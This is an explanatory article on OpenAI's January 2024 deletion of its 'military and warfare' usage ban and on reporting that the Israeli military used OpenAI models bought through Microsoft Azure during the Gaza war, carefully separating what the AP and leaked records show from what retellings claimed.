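# OpenAI's dropped military ban and the claim that its models aided Israeli targeting

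## What OpenAI removed from its usage policy in January 2024

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, publishes rules on what customers may do with its models. Those rules prohibited use for "military and warfare" until OpenAI deleted the phrase on 10 January 2024. Thirteen months later, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, that the Israeli military had bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft and used them heavily during the war in Gaza. People often combine the two events into one story, in which OpenAI lifted its ban and its models then helped Israel choose targets.

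That story makes two claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The first is that the policy change made Israeli use possible. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* can be read that way because it places the deletion at a time when the army was "ramping up its reliance on GPT-4", the language model OpenAI released in 2023. The second is that the models were used in targeting, which here means the whole process from gathering intelligence through nominating and approving a target to the strike. When the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre listed the AP's findings, its headline said that Microsoft and OpenAI "allegedly aided Israeli targeting".

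Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 AI developers and found that they make their prohibitions binding by writing them into terms of service or licences. A developer can then restrict or close the account of a customer who breaks them. OpenAI's list of 46 kinds of prohibited use was among the longest, and OpenAI was one of only seven developers to name weapons. Klyman also found that developers alone decide what is acceptable and rarely disclose how they enforce their rules. They may agree private contracts that differ from the public policy.

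Customers can get OpenAI's models from OpenAI itself, through ChatGPT or the programming interface it sells to software developers, or from Microsoft, long OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft sells access to the models under its own terms through Azure OpenAI, a service on its cloud platform, Azure. Cloud companies' policies do not exactly match those of the developers whose models they carry, and Klyman could not establish how far the contracts between them alter a developer's rules. The Israeli military got the models through Azure, so it is far from clear that the military ban in OpenAI's own policy ever applied to it.

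### The old text and the new

On 12 January 2024, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* revealed the deletion, which OpenAI had not announced. The article compared the wording in force up to 10 January with its replacement. The deletion was part of a rewrite of the whole page, which the company said was meant to make the document clearer and more readable.

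Other copies of both texts support this comparison. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), submitted three days before the change, quotes the relevant lines of the old policy in an appendix on research ethics. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* included screenshots of the page before and after the change. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reproduces the full sentence containing the clause that replaced the old ban.

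| | Until 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | "Don't use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | "Weapons development" | "develop or use weapons" |
| Military use | "Military and warfare" | No mention |
| Injury and damage | Only under the general rule | "injure others or destroy property" |

The new text is slightly stricter on weapons, since it covers using them as well as developing them. But it dropped the military category, the only one that depended on the setting of the work. Customers now have to ask whether a task hurts someone, destroys something or involves a weapon, rather than whether it is military. Much of an army's daily work arguably involves none of these, at least not directly. The rewritten page also included a general principle, quoted in The Independent's *OpenAI: ChatGPT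 company quietly softens ban on using AI for military*, that customers should have "the flexibility to use our services as you see fit", provided they obey the law and do no harm.

The old ban was less clear-cut than most summaries suggest. It listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, so a lawyer could have argued that it didn't cover harmless military work, such as running an army's payroll. Rivera and colleagues, who had GPT-4 and other models play the leaders of imaginary countries in a wargame, concluded that this did not seem to breach the policy, mostly because nobody was deploying the results in the real world. The Intercept wrote that the wording would seemingly rule out any official use by the Department of Defense or another state military. That is the more natural reading, but the wording left real doubt, which OpenAI soon cited.

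### What OpenAI told reporters

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first explained the rewrite to The Intercept as a drafting choice. Felix said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, because everyday users could now build customised versions of ChatGPT. Felix gave "Don't harm others" as one such principle and wrote that OpenAI had cited weapons and injury to others as clear examples of harm.

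Felix declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. He replied that any use of the technology, "including by the military", to develop or use weapons, injure others, destroy property or break into computer systems was prohibited. This restates the clause and leaves open everything else a military might do with a language model.

Felix gave a further reason in a later email. The company hoped to take on some "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools planned with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Intercept added this statement to its article on 16 January. Army Technology printed a fuller version, in which OpenAI said it was already working with DARPA on tools to secure the open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. OpenAI said it had not been clear whether its previous policies would have allowed such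 work "under 'military'". The statement also said that OpenAI's policy did not allow communications surveillance, which the clause on harm does not name. The Washington Times (2024) received the same statement on 16 January after asking whether DARPA had broken OpenAI's rules. The question had some basis, because a DARPA programme manager had said publicly that work under his programme got ChatGPT to give bomb-making instructions.

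Later reporting has blurred where the phrase about national security came from. Mednick and colleagues write that OpenAI's terms once ruled out military use and then came to permit national security work, which they describe in Felix's phrase. They are right about the earlier ban, but the phrase comes from a statement Felix gave to journalists about what the company hoped to do after the change. The clause that replaced the ban did not mention the military or give permission for national security work. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes the revision of 10 January 2024 only as clearer and more specific to each service, and does not mention that a ban was removed.

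### How experts read the change

OpenAI's appeal to clarity has some merit. Securing open-source software is far from warfare, and if the old wording put the DARPA project in doubt, it had an effect OpenAI did not want. But OpenAI could have made a narrower change by keeping the ban and adding an exception for defensive cybersecurity. Instead, it removed the whole category, which settled the doubtful cases in favour of military customers, along with many cases that had not been in doubt. The Washington Times was blunter than OpenAI, saying the company rewrote its rules so that its work with the Defense Department could proceed.

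Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, saw the change as a shift from safety to legality. She told The Intercept that the old text plainly disallowed weapons development and military use, while the new one emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law. Much of warfare is lawful, so a legality test permits much of it. She was concerned that because language models produce false and biased output, military use could add to civilian casualties. She and OpenAI researchers had flagged the risk of military use in a 2022 paper. Her objection applies less to weapons work, which the new clause still prohibited whether or not it was lawful, than to the wide range of other military activity.

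Lucy Suchman, professor emerita of the anthropology of science and technology at Lancaster University, said the shift from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left space for OpenAI to support "operational infrastructures" so long as the application did not directly involve weapons development, narrowly defined. She thought the distinction would be disingenuous, because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control. Before an air strike, for example, people collect communications, translate and search them, combine the results with other records, and pass a recommendation up the chain. A language model could help with several of those steps, and the company supplying it could truthfully say that nobody had used its product to develop a weapon. Felix had declined to say whether such help would count as using the service to harm others.

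In early 2024, The Intercept noted that nothing OpenAI then offered could plausibly kill someone directly. It gave writing code and processing procurement orders as examples of tasks adjacent to killing. It also noted that in 2023, before the policy changed, OpenAI had been unwilling to say whether it would enforce the ban.

The article did not report that Israel was using OpenAI's models. Its only connection to Gaza was a remark by Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry. She said it was "a notable moment" to remove the words, given the use of AI systems in the targeting of civilians in Gaza. She was speaking about AI in general and did not name any OpenAI product. She and Suchman both pointed to Microsoft, a large defence contractor that resells OpenAI's tools, which was the closest anyone in the article came to describing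 the Azure route.

### Military contracts since, and the policy today

OpenAI's direct military work soon expanded beyond the DARPA example. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, a maker of AI-based drones. In July 2025 it signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes, as did Anthropic, Google and xAI. Albergotti's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI then accepted "all lawful uses" as the condition for offering ChatGPT on the military's GenAI.mil platform, with the standard safeguards still in place. An agreement covering classified networks followed on 27 February 2026. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Defense Department's new name, sets out three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.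 The published contract language is looser on autonomous weapons. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Khlaaf's concern that legality was replacing safety as the standard applies more to this clause than to the 2024 policy. OpenAI says it does not rely on the wording alone, because it runs the models in the cloud with its own safety controls and keeps cleared staff involved.

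A freedom of information lawsuit led to the release of more than 400 pages of contract records in September 2026. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the February amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. A section on oversight of the system is entirely blacked out. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes another document, in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected that language. The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The clause is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but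 poor evidence that OpenAI agreed to provide one. These documents support Suchman's forecast about where the new wording could lead, but they concern only American customers and have no bearing on what Israel did with models it bought from Microsoft.

The current usage policy took effect on 20 November 2026. OpenAI now prohibits developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones, as well as national security and intelligence uses that it has not reviewed and approved. It may exempt chosen partners from certain restrictions case by case. High-stakes actions in national security need human review. OpenAI (2026) told Amnesty International in a letter of 12 May that its policies had "long prohibited" automating such decisions without human review, but the earlier list of examples in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* includes law enforcement and migration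 but not national security.

The policy refers customers to a separate document, the *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which rules out support for war crimes and for any use of force without "appropriate human judgment and accountability". It does not categorically exclude offensive military operations. Uses related to targeting are also "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate substantial parts of the targeting process require heightened scrutiny. In January 2024, Felix would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. OpenAI now says in writing that military use is open to customers it approves and can include help with targeting.

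## What the Associated Press found about Israeli use of OpenAI models

The best-known evidence that OpenAI's models helped Israel choose targets comes from a single Associated Press investigation. In *AP exposes Big Tech AI systems' direct role in warfare*, published on 18 February 2025, Biesecker, Mednick and Burke reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had soared after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. A shorter AP version by Mednick and colleagues is dated a day later.

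The reporters read internal Microsoft data and documents. They also interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, including three reserve intelligence officers, and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Most spoke anonymously because the soldiers were not authorized to discuss sensitive operations and the employees feared retribution. The company data show how heavily the military used the services, and the officers described what they did with the tools. But no officer in the published story names an OpenAI model, and the data do not link the models to particular tasks.

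### What the figures measure

The Associated Press's most quoted figure is that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the October 7 attack. The Associated Press gave no absolute amounts, so the figure doesn't show how much work the tools did. A customer that had barely used a service could use it 200 times as much and still be a modest user. The figure also combines Microsoft's own AI services with OpenAI's models. +972 Magazine, working from leaked purchase records, reported that the army used Azure's AI services 64 times as much in March 2024 as in September 2023. Both figures point to a steep rise, but the gap between them is a good reason not to rely on the exact multiple.

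The investigation's other figures describe the military's wider relationship with Microsoft. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024, roughly 350 times the memory needed to store every book in the Library of Congress. Its use of the servers rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war. A three-year, $133 million contract made Israel's Ministry of Defense Microsoft's second-largest military customer, after the United States. The contract began in 2021, two years before OpenAI released GPT-4, so its value is weak evidence of how much the ministry spent on OpenAI's models.

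The service agreements covered at least 635 subscriptions, listed under divisions, units, bases or code words. One was listed as "8200", for the intelligence unit that intercepts and analyses communications. About two weeks after the attack, Microsoft received an urgent support request from the unit's base to postpone planned Azure maintenance for the rest of the year, because any downtime could have "a direct impact on life-saving systems". The request is strong evidence that the military depended on Azure in wartime, but it doesn't show whether the military used OpenAI's models.

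### Gospel and Lavender

The programs known for suggesting targets, Gospel and Lavender, are Israel's own. Gospel, which the military launched in early 2021, sorts through digitised intelligence and suggests buildings and other structures to strike. An intelligence officer who had used Lavender told the Associated Press that it scores each person from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant, drawing on intercepted phone calls and family ties, such as having a father who is a known militant.

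Human Rights Watch (2024) studied a talk by Unit 8200's head of AI about a tool that Human Rights Watch believes is Lavender or closely related to it. The tool learns from data on people the military already suspects, then looks for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. Judging by a book by the unit's commander, being in a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones could raise a person's score. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used such tools.

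The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the claim that either system selects targets. The IDF (2024) describes Gospel as an aid that directs an analyst's attention to certain objects, and Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. It says neither can be the sole basis for identifying a target.

The AP did not report that either system contains an OpenAI model, and Gospel was in use two years before GPT-4 came out. A third Israeli project, a language model similar to ChatGPT, could be mistaken for an OpenAI product, but the army was building it for itself. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200 was training the model on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations.

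### From an intercepted call to a strike

The table follows a phone call through the process and marks where the AP's evidence places each supplier's products.

| Step | What happens | What the AP's evidence concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The military gathers calls, texts and audio messages and compiles them | Azure, for the compiling |
| Transcription and translation | Software turns speech into text and translates the Arabic | Azure; no OpenAI model identified |
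| Search | Officers look for terms, patterns and people giving directions | Azure; no OpenAI model identified |
| Cross-checking | Officers compare the results with the military's own systems | Azure and Israeli software |
| Nomination | Gospel or Lavender suggests a building or person, and an analyst examines the suggestion | Israeli software only |
| Human approval | Officers review the target and decide whether to strike | No commercial product |
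| Strike | The military carries out the attack | No commercial product |

The evidence for Azure's role comes from an Israeli intelligence officer who works with the systems. He told the Associated Press that he uses Azure to search huge quantities of text quickly, for example to find conversations between two people within a 50-page document. Azure can also find people giving each other directions, which the military can then cross-reference with its own AI systems to pinpoint locations. Information also passes from the in-house systems to the material on Azure. If targeting includes gathering and analysing intelligence, as it does here, then by his account the military uses Azure for targeting.

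OpenAI's role is harder to establish. The Microsoft data show that after the attack the military made heavy use of "transcription and translation tools and OpenAI models", but don't specify which models. They list the models separately from the translation tools, as do the purchase records that +972 Magazine obtained. The officer's account could therefore be entirely accurate even if no OpenAI model processed an intercepted call.

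It is still reasonable to suspect that an OpenAI model did. A language model is better suited than a keyword search to finding two people giving directions in a long transcript, and the Israeli military was using OpenAI's models heavily at the time. But language models also write code and summarise routine reports, and the AP published nothing that shows how much the military used them for each kind of task.

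The evidence about what happens after a target is nominated concerns Israeli software and officers. An Israeli intelligence official cited by The Jerusalem Post said that suggested targets go into a "target bank" if they pass an analyst's vetting. The IDF says an authorised intelligence officer must also approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to attack, and the rules require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm for each strike.

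How much protection these checks give is disputed. Tal Mimran, who served ten years as a reserve legal officer in the Israeli military, told the AP that a team of up to 20 people once needed a day or more to review and approve a single air strike. With AI systems, he said, the military was approving hundreds a week. He warned that some reviewers might be lazy and others afraid to go against the machine. Yet *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) cites Mimran and a fellow academic, Gal Dahan, for the view that tools such as Gospel and Lavender are only "a very preliminary" part of the process. These views are compatible, because a tool used early in the process, or a bad translation, can still shape the outcome if later reviewers defer to it.

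### The translation error and the exam list

One intelligence officer told the Associated Press that he had seen targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. The Arabic word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade also means "payment". In one instance the software gave the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation missed the error at first, but the officer happened to be there and caught it. The error could have put people who were only talking about payments on target lists.

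In response, the military cited a general rule that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated call, or other intelligence, used to identify a target. But somebody had checked the translation in this example and initially let it through. A call attached to a person's profile shows the time, names and numbers, but an officer must take an extra step to hear the audio or read the translated transcript. The officer who gave the example did not say whose software made the translation, so it is evidence about the danger of machine translation in targeting, not about OpenAI or even Azure.

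The second example, apparently from the same officer, involved a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals". It was an exam list naming at least 1,000 students in one area of Gaza, and was attached to several people's profiles. According to the officer, the system had misidentified the students as potential militants, and the list was the only incriminating evidence in those profiles. He said the people concerned could have been wrongly flagged if he had not noticed.

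The AP printed no reply from the military about the spreadsheet, only its general assurance that analysts, together with high-ranking officers, examine targets independently. A human check worked in this case, but the officer worried that colleagues, some of them under 20 and under pressure to find targets quickly, would jump to conclusions. He did not identify the system. The files he described sound like profiles in one of the military's own databases, and the only American product in his story is Excel, the format of the list. By his account, both errors were near misses that did not lead to a strike.

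### The strike on Hoda Hijazi's family

The third example was a deadly Israeli air strike on 5 November 2023. It hit a car in southern Lebanon that Hoda Hijazi was driving as her family fled the fighting, killing her daughters Rimas, Taline and Liane, aged 14, 12 and 10, and her mother, Samira Ayoub. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed footage from a shop about 1.7 kilometres away, which showed women and children in and around the car shortly before the strike, and found no evidence of a military target nearby. That evening the Israeli military told the Times of Israel that it had struck a suspicious vehicle "containing several terrorists" and was examining the claim that civilians were inside.

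The AP matched the military's own video of the strike to the place where the girls died. An Israeli intelligence officer said that AI had helped pinpoint every target in the past three years. In this case, he said, it had likely pinpointed a residence, and other intelligence could have placed a person there before the car left. People in the target room would have decided to strike. The error could have come at any point. Earlier faulty information might have flagged the wrong house, or the military might have hit the wrong vehicle. A second source with knowledge of the strike confirmed in a message that it was a mistake, but did not elaborate.

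A military spokesperson denied that AI systems had played any part during the air strike itself, but refused to say whether AI had helped select the target or had been wrong. The military told the AP that officials had examined the incident and expressed "sorrow for the outcome".

That denial doesn't cover the earlier stages, and the refusal to discuss them is frustrating. But the officer said only what AI had "likely" done, apparently reasoning from the military's usual practice rather than from records of this strike, which weakens his account. If he was right, some AI system flagged a house, which is what Gospel does. His three years also go back to early 2022, before GPT-4 existed. Neither he nor anyone else in the story connected an OpenAI product to these deaths.

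### Whisper

The only OpenAI model the AP named is Whisper, which turns speech into text and can translate it. The AP noted that OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper can make up text nobody said, including racial commentary and violent rhetoric. The AP did not report that the military ran its intercepts through Whisper, and had already said that the data do not show which OpenAI models the military used. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the military used Whisper this way, because the Whisper passage comes straight after the one on the military's heavy use of transcription tools and OpenAI models.

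Whisper's tendency to invent text is well documented. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, described a study that found 187 invented passages in more than 13,000 clear audio snippets, or roughly one in 70. Two academics, Allison Koenecke at Cornell and Mona Sloane at the University of Virginia, went through thousands of brief clips and judged nearly 40% of the inventions to be harmful or concerning. In one recording, a speaker was talking about a boy and an umbrella, and Whisper added a "terror knife" and several killings. Software developers said that inventions tend to appear around pauses, background sounds or music, and intercepted calls must contain many pauses and background sounds. If the military did use Whisper on such calls, there was a serious risk that the transcripts would include things no one had said.

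Purchase records might not show whether the Israeli military used Whisper. Microsoft offers the model on its cloud, but anyone can also download it for free, and one version was downloaded more than 4.2 million times in one month of 2024. OpenAI told PBS that its usage policies prohibit using Whisper in certain high-stakes decisions. The "payment" error isn't evidence that Whisper was used either, because the software misread a real word rather than inventing one.

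### What the companies and the military replied

OpenAI told the Associated Press that it did not have a partnership with Israel's military. That can be true even if the military used the models as a Microsoft customer. A month earlier, OpenAI had given +972 Magazine the same answer and had not responded to questions about what it knew of the army's use of its models. The AP also cited the clause on weapons and harm in OpenAI's usage policy.

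Microsoft declined to comment and did not answer a detailed list of written questions. Nearly three months later, Fortune reported a Microsoft statement saying the company had found no evidence that its technology had helped to target or harm people in Gaza. The statement appeared to be Microsoft's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war.

The Israeli military would not answer detailed questions about commercial AI products. It defended AI tools in general, saying they make the intelligence process more accurate and have often helped to minimise civilian casualties. "They make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy," it said. An army spokesperson had earlier told +972 Magazine that classified information stays on the military's own networks and does not go to civilian providers. That claim is hard to reconcile with the officer's description of surveillance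 material on Azure, unless the military's networks were also running Azure software.

Heidy Khlaaf, by then chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the findings "the first confirmation we have gotten" of commercial AI models "directly being used in warfare". Intelligence work in wartime is part of warfare, and if it counts as direct use, the officer's account and the company data support her. They don't confirm that an OpenAI model was used to help choose whom or what to strike, and she doesn't claim that in the quoted remark. Her earlier concern about the models' errors doesn't depend on this case, and she later repeated it to Gizmodo in reference to lethal targeting.

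### How retellings went further

The AP encouraged a strong reading by opening with the claim that American technology giants had "quietly empowered Israel to track and kill many more alleged militants more quickly". But it attributed this to AI and computing services together, from several companies, and it reported only fears that the tools were contributing to civilian deaths.

Quds News Network's *They Make More Targets Faster* presented the fears as fact. After saying that companies including Microsoft and OpenAI had supplied Israel with AI models, it stated that "These systems have been involved in targeting decisions and killing innocent people." The AP had not established that about any OpenAI model. The headline makes a similar leap by applying the military's remark about AI tools in general to the models that American companies supplied. Much of the article follows the AP's text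 closely, including the admission that the data do not detail which OpenAI models the military used, which gives readers reason to doubt the opening paragraph.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reposted the summary as Quds News Network's *Microsoft & OpenAI allegedly aided Israeli targeting in Gaza* (2025). The new headline is more careful, but the text still includes the sentence about killing innocent people. Arab News' *AI models supplied to Israel by tech giants contributed to deaths* states in its headline that the models contributed to the deaths of innocent people, but the article reports this only as a fear.

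Common Dreams wrote about the role of American AI and cloud systems in the "mass surveillance and killing of Palestinians". It also said that Israel buys models "from OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure cloud platform", which suggests that OpenAI sold to Israel directly, whereas the AP had described purchases through Azure. The next sentence said that OpenAI had removed its military ban, and this placement makes the two facts look like cause and effect.

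## Whether the policy change opened the way to Israeli use

The Israeli army began buying GPT-4 in August 2023, five months before OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses. Israel therefore didn't need the policy change to get access to the models, though the change may still have helped Israeli use to grow.

The date comes from leaked commercial records of Israel's Ministry of Defense and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. Drop Site News obtained documents and shared them with +972 Magazine, the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and The Guardian. All four published their findings in January 2025. Microsoft, the army and the ministry declined to comment to The Guardian.

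### What the leaked records show

+972 Magazine published the most complete figures on the army's use of Azure's AI services, which include translation and speech tools as well as OpenAI's models. The table shows these figures alongside the main events, with September 2023 as the baseline.

| Date | Event | Army's monthly use of Azure AI services |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | The army starts buying GPT-4 through Azure | No figure given |
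| September 2023 | Last full month before the war | Baseline |
| 7 October 2023 | Hamas attacks and the war begins | 7 times the baseline in October |
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI removes its military ban | No figure given |
| March 2024 | The war enters its sixth month | 64 times the baseline |

The Israeli army's use of GPT-4 rose to 20 times its pre-war level after October 2023. Over the first year of the war, translation made up about half of the army's average monthly use of AI services, and GPT-4 about a quarter. The army also bought a speech-to-text converter and a tool for analysing documents.

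Grim and Ahmed (2025), in Drop Site News's *The Israeli military is one of Microsoft's top AI customers*, put translation and Azure OpenAI together at almost 75 per cent of total usage. Davies and Abraham (2025), in the Guardian's *Revealed*, were more cautious about OpenAI's share, writing that its tools made up a quarter of the total "at one stage in 2024". If that was a high point, the average for the year was lower.

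### Growth from a small base

Like the AP's figure, these multiples show growth but not volume. The pre-war baseline for GPT-4 covers at most August, September and the first days of October 2023. A twentyfold rise from that baseline could mean that soldiers went from sending 100 queries a day to 2,000, which a few dozen people could easily produce, or from 100,000 to two million. The published figures don't include queries, users or spending for GPT-4, so there is no way to choose between these cases.

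Other numbers from the leak are easier to understand but don't measure use of OpenAI's models. The ministry agreed to pay Microsoft about $10 million for 19,000 hours of engineering support between October 2023 and June 2024. Grim and Ahmed reported that the Israeli military had become one of Microsoft's top 500 customers worldwide, but they could not work out the total value of its contract or how much of it went on OpenAI's models.

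The 64-fold rise and the AP's figure of nearly 200-fold both describe March 2024, but they use different baselines. The 64-fold figure in the leaked records is relative to the whole of September 2023, while Mednick and colleagues compare March with use "before the week leading up to" the attack, a rather unclear phrase. If, for example, the army used 6,400 units of AI services in March, the baseline would be 100 units for a 64-fold rise and 32 for a 200-fold rise. The figures are therefore consistent if use in the AP's base period was about a third of the September rate, and low, irregular use can easily vary that much. The two calculations may also cover different sets of products.

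### What the records leave out

The documents do not specify what army units did with the tools. About a third of the AI purchases were for air-gapped systems, which have no connection to the internet or other public networks. +972 Magazine took this as a sign of operational work, such as combat or intelligence, which is reasonable because an army has less reason to isolate systems such as payroll. Two sources in Unit 8200 also confirmed that the Military Intelligence Directorate had bought Azure storage and AI services for gathering intelligence.

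Neither piece of evidence is specific to OpenAI. The documents do not show whether GPT-4 ran on air-gapped systems or only on connected ones, and the isolated third could have been mostly translation. Davies and Abraham wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI's models had supported combat or intelligence activities.

One customer in the records, the air force's Ofek unit, manages target banks. The magazine +972 lists it among the units using Azure services, and Davies and Abraham report that it used Microsoft's suite of communications and messaging systems during the Gaza offensive. This connects Microsoft to the people who manage target lists, but it isn't evidence that they used GPT-4. The list also includes the Military Advocate General's Corps, the army's legal arm, so a unit's name doesn't reliably show what it bought.

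### Whose rules applied

If the Israeli army was buying GPT-4 while OpenAI's policy banned military use, the purchases would have broken the policy only if it covered sales by Microsoft. Microsoft has said for years that its own terms apply.

On 20 April 2023, four months before the Israeli purchases began, a customer asked on Microsoft's help forum whether all of OpenAI's usage policies apply to Azure OpenAI (Gulis, 2023, *Do all the OpenAI Usage Policies applicable for Azure OpenAI?*). A Microsoft moderator replied the same day that the service "has its own usage policies and terms of service". A forum reply is not a contract, but Microsoft's formal statements agree with it. Microsoft (2025) said that its terms of service, Acceptable Use Policy and AI Code of Conduct bind the Israeli ministry, "like all our customers", and its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* repeats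 this. Neither document mentions OpenAI's policy.

Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, in a version from late 2024, has no equivalent of the military ban and no clause on armies or war. It prohibits using the models for activities that significantly harm people, which could rule out a good deal of warfare if Microsoft read it strictly. But for applications that might cause physical injury, another clause forbids only decisions made "without appropriate human oversight". An army that keeps an officer in charge of each decision could argue that it complies. The code is stricter about surveillance, barring ongoing surveillance of individuals without their consent and predictive profiling that leads to harmful treatment. The Microsoft code that replaced it in 2025 bars use "in any manner that can inflict harm", again without naming military customers.

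The older code also required customers to register for Azure OpenAI and limited them to the use cases they had described to Microsoft when they applied. If Microsoft applied that rule to the ministry, it should have a record of what the Israeli army said it wanted GPT-4 for. None of the reporting on the leaked documents mentions such a record.

According to +972 Magazine's report on the Arabic language model Unit 8200 was building, the army set up a team to explore military uses of such models after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The unit apparently first asked OpenAI for direct access to its model. OpenAI rejected the request and refused to let the unit integrate the model into an internal, offline system. The army later bought an OpenAI model through Azure.

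OpenAI turned down an Israeli intelligence unit, and the army then got the technology from OpenAI's largest investor. This is the best evidence that the choice of seller mattered. The report doesn't date the refusal or give OpenAI's reasons, and OpenAI declined to comment, so it is only a guess that the military ban led to it. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the investor's deal with the army.

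### The Pentagon and the same route

The American military seems to have reached OpenAI's models in the same way. In March 2026 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in 2023, while OpenAI's ban was in force. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarised the report and Microsoft's response. A company spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government in 2023 under Microsoft's terms, but did not say exactly when the Pentagon got access. The service was not approved for top-secret government work until 2025.

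The Hans India's *Pentagon May Have Accessed OpenAI Models via Microsoft Azure* adds that the arrangement confused people inside OpenAI, who questioned whether the company's restrictions covered use through Microsoft. It also reports that employees noticed Pentagon officials visiting the San Francisco offices. The reports of the tests rest on anonymous accounts, but Microsoft's statement about its terms is on the record. That statement is the part relevant to Israel, because the Israeli army bought the same service in the same year.

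Microsoft was also promoting OpenAI's models for military work before OpenAI dropped its military ban. In October 2023 a Microsoft employee gave a presentation called "Generative AI with DoD Data" at an AI training seminar hosted by the US Space Force in Los Angeles. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* found that one slide proposed using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to create pictures for training battle management systems. Commanders use this software to follow a battle and coordinate artillery, troop movements and the identification of targets for air strikes. Artificial pictures of things like landing strips or tank columns might help the software recognise real ones.

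Microsoft told The Intercept that it had pitched the idea but had not begun any such work. It called the slide an example of "potential" uses and did not explain why the slide had listed it among "common" uses. The company said its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a contract with Microsoft.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeous said OpenAI had not been involved in the pitch, had sold no tools to the Department of Defense and had no evidence that anyone had used its models in this way. OpenAI did give its own presentation at the seminar, so it was at least willing to talk to a military audience while its policy still banned military use. Bourgeous also cited OpenAI's rule against using its tools to develop weapons or injure people. If Microsoft's account is right, that rule would not have covered the Pentagon's use of DALL-E.

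The proposal was apparently never carried out, so it is weak evidence about what any army did with OpenAI's models. It is much better evidence about Microsoft's attitude, because it shows a Microsoft employee recommending an OpenAI product for battlefield software in the month the Gaza war began, despite OpenAI's ban on military use.

### How some coverage reversed the order

The trade publication Data Center Dynamics (DCD) wrote that Microsoft had allegedly given the Israeli military access to GPT-4 "after OpenAI changed its policy" in January 2024. This reverses the order of the two events and makes the policy change look like a precondition for the sale.

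DCD probably got the sequence wrong because it was summarising The Guardian's article, which doesn't give August 2023 as the start of the purchases. The article says that Microsoft had provided access "in recent years" through its partnership with OpenAI, and adds in the same sentence that OpenAI had recently changed its policies on military clients. The August 2023 date is in +972 Magazine's account of the same investigation.

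Gizmodo writes that the ban's removal "paved the way", which is a fair description in the case of OpenAI's own contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI could hardly have signed that contract while its published rules banned military use. The same reasoning does not apply to Microsoft's customers, who did not need OpenAI to change anything.

### The case that the change still mattered

The best evidence for some link comes from Davies and Abraham, who wrote that the Israeli military's consumption of Azure OpenAI products "began to spike" at around the time of the January 2024 rewrite. The totals are consistent with this. They rose ninefold, from seven times the baseline in October to 64 times in March, so most of the growth in volume came after October, and perhaps much of it after 10 January.

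But steady growth of about 56 per cent a month from October onwards would produce the same totals with no jump in January. The army's use of Microsoft's translation service, which OpenAI's policy did not affect, was also growing quickly. If translation made up its usual half of the army's Azure AI use in March, the army was using it about 32 times as much as it had used all of Azure's AI services combined in September.

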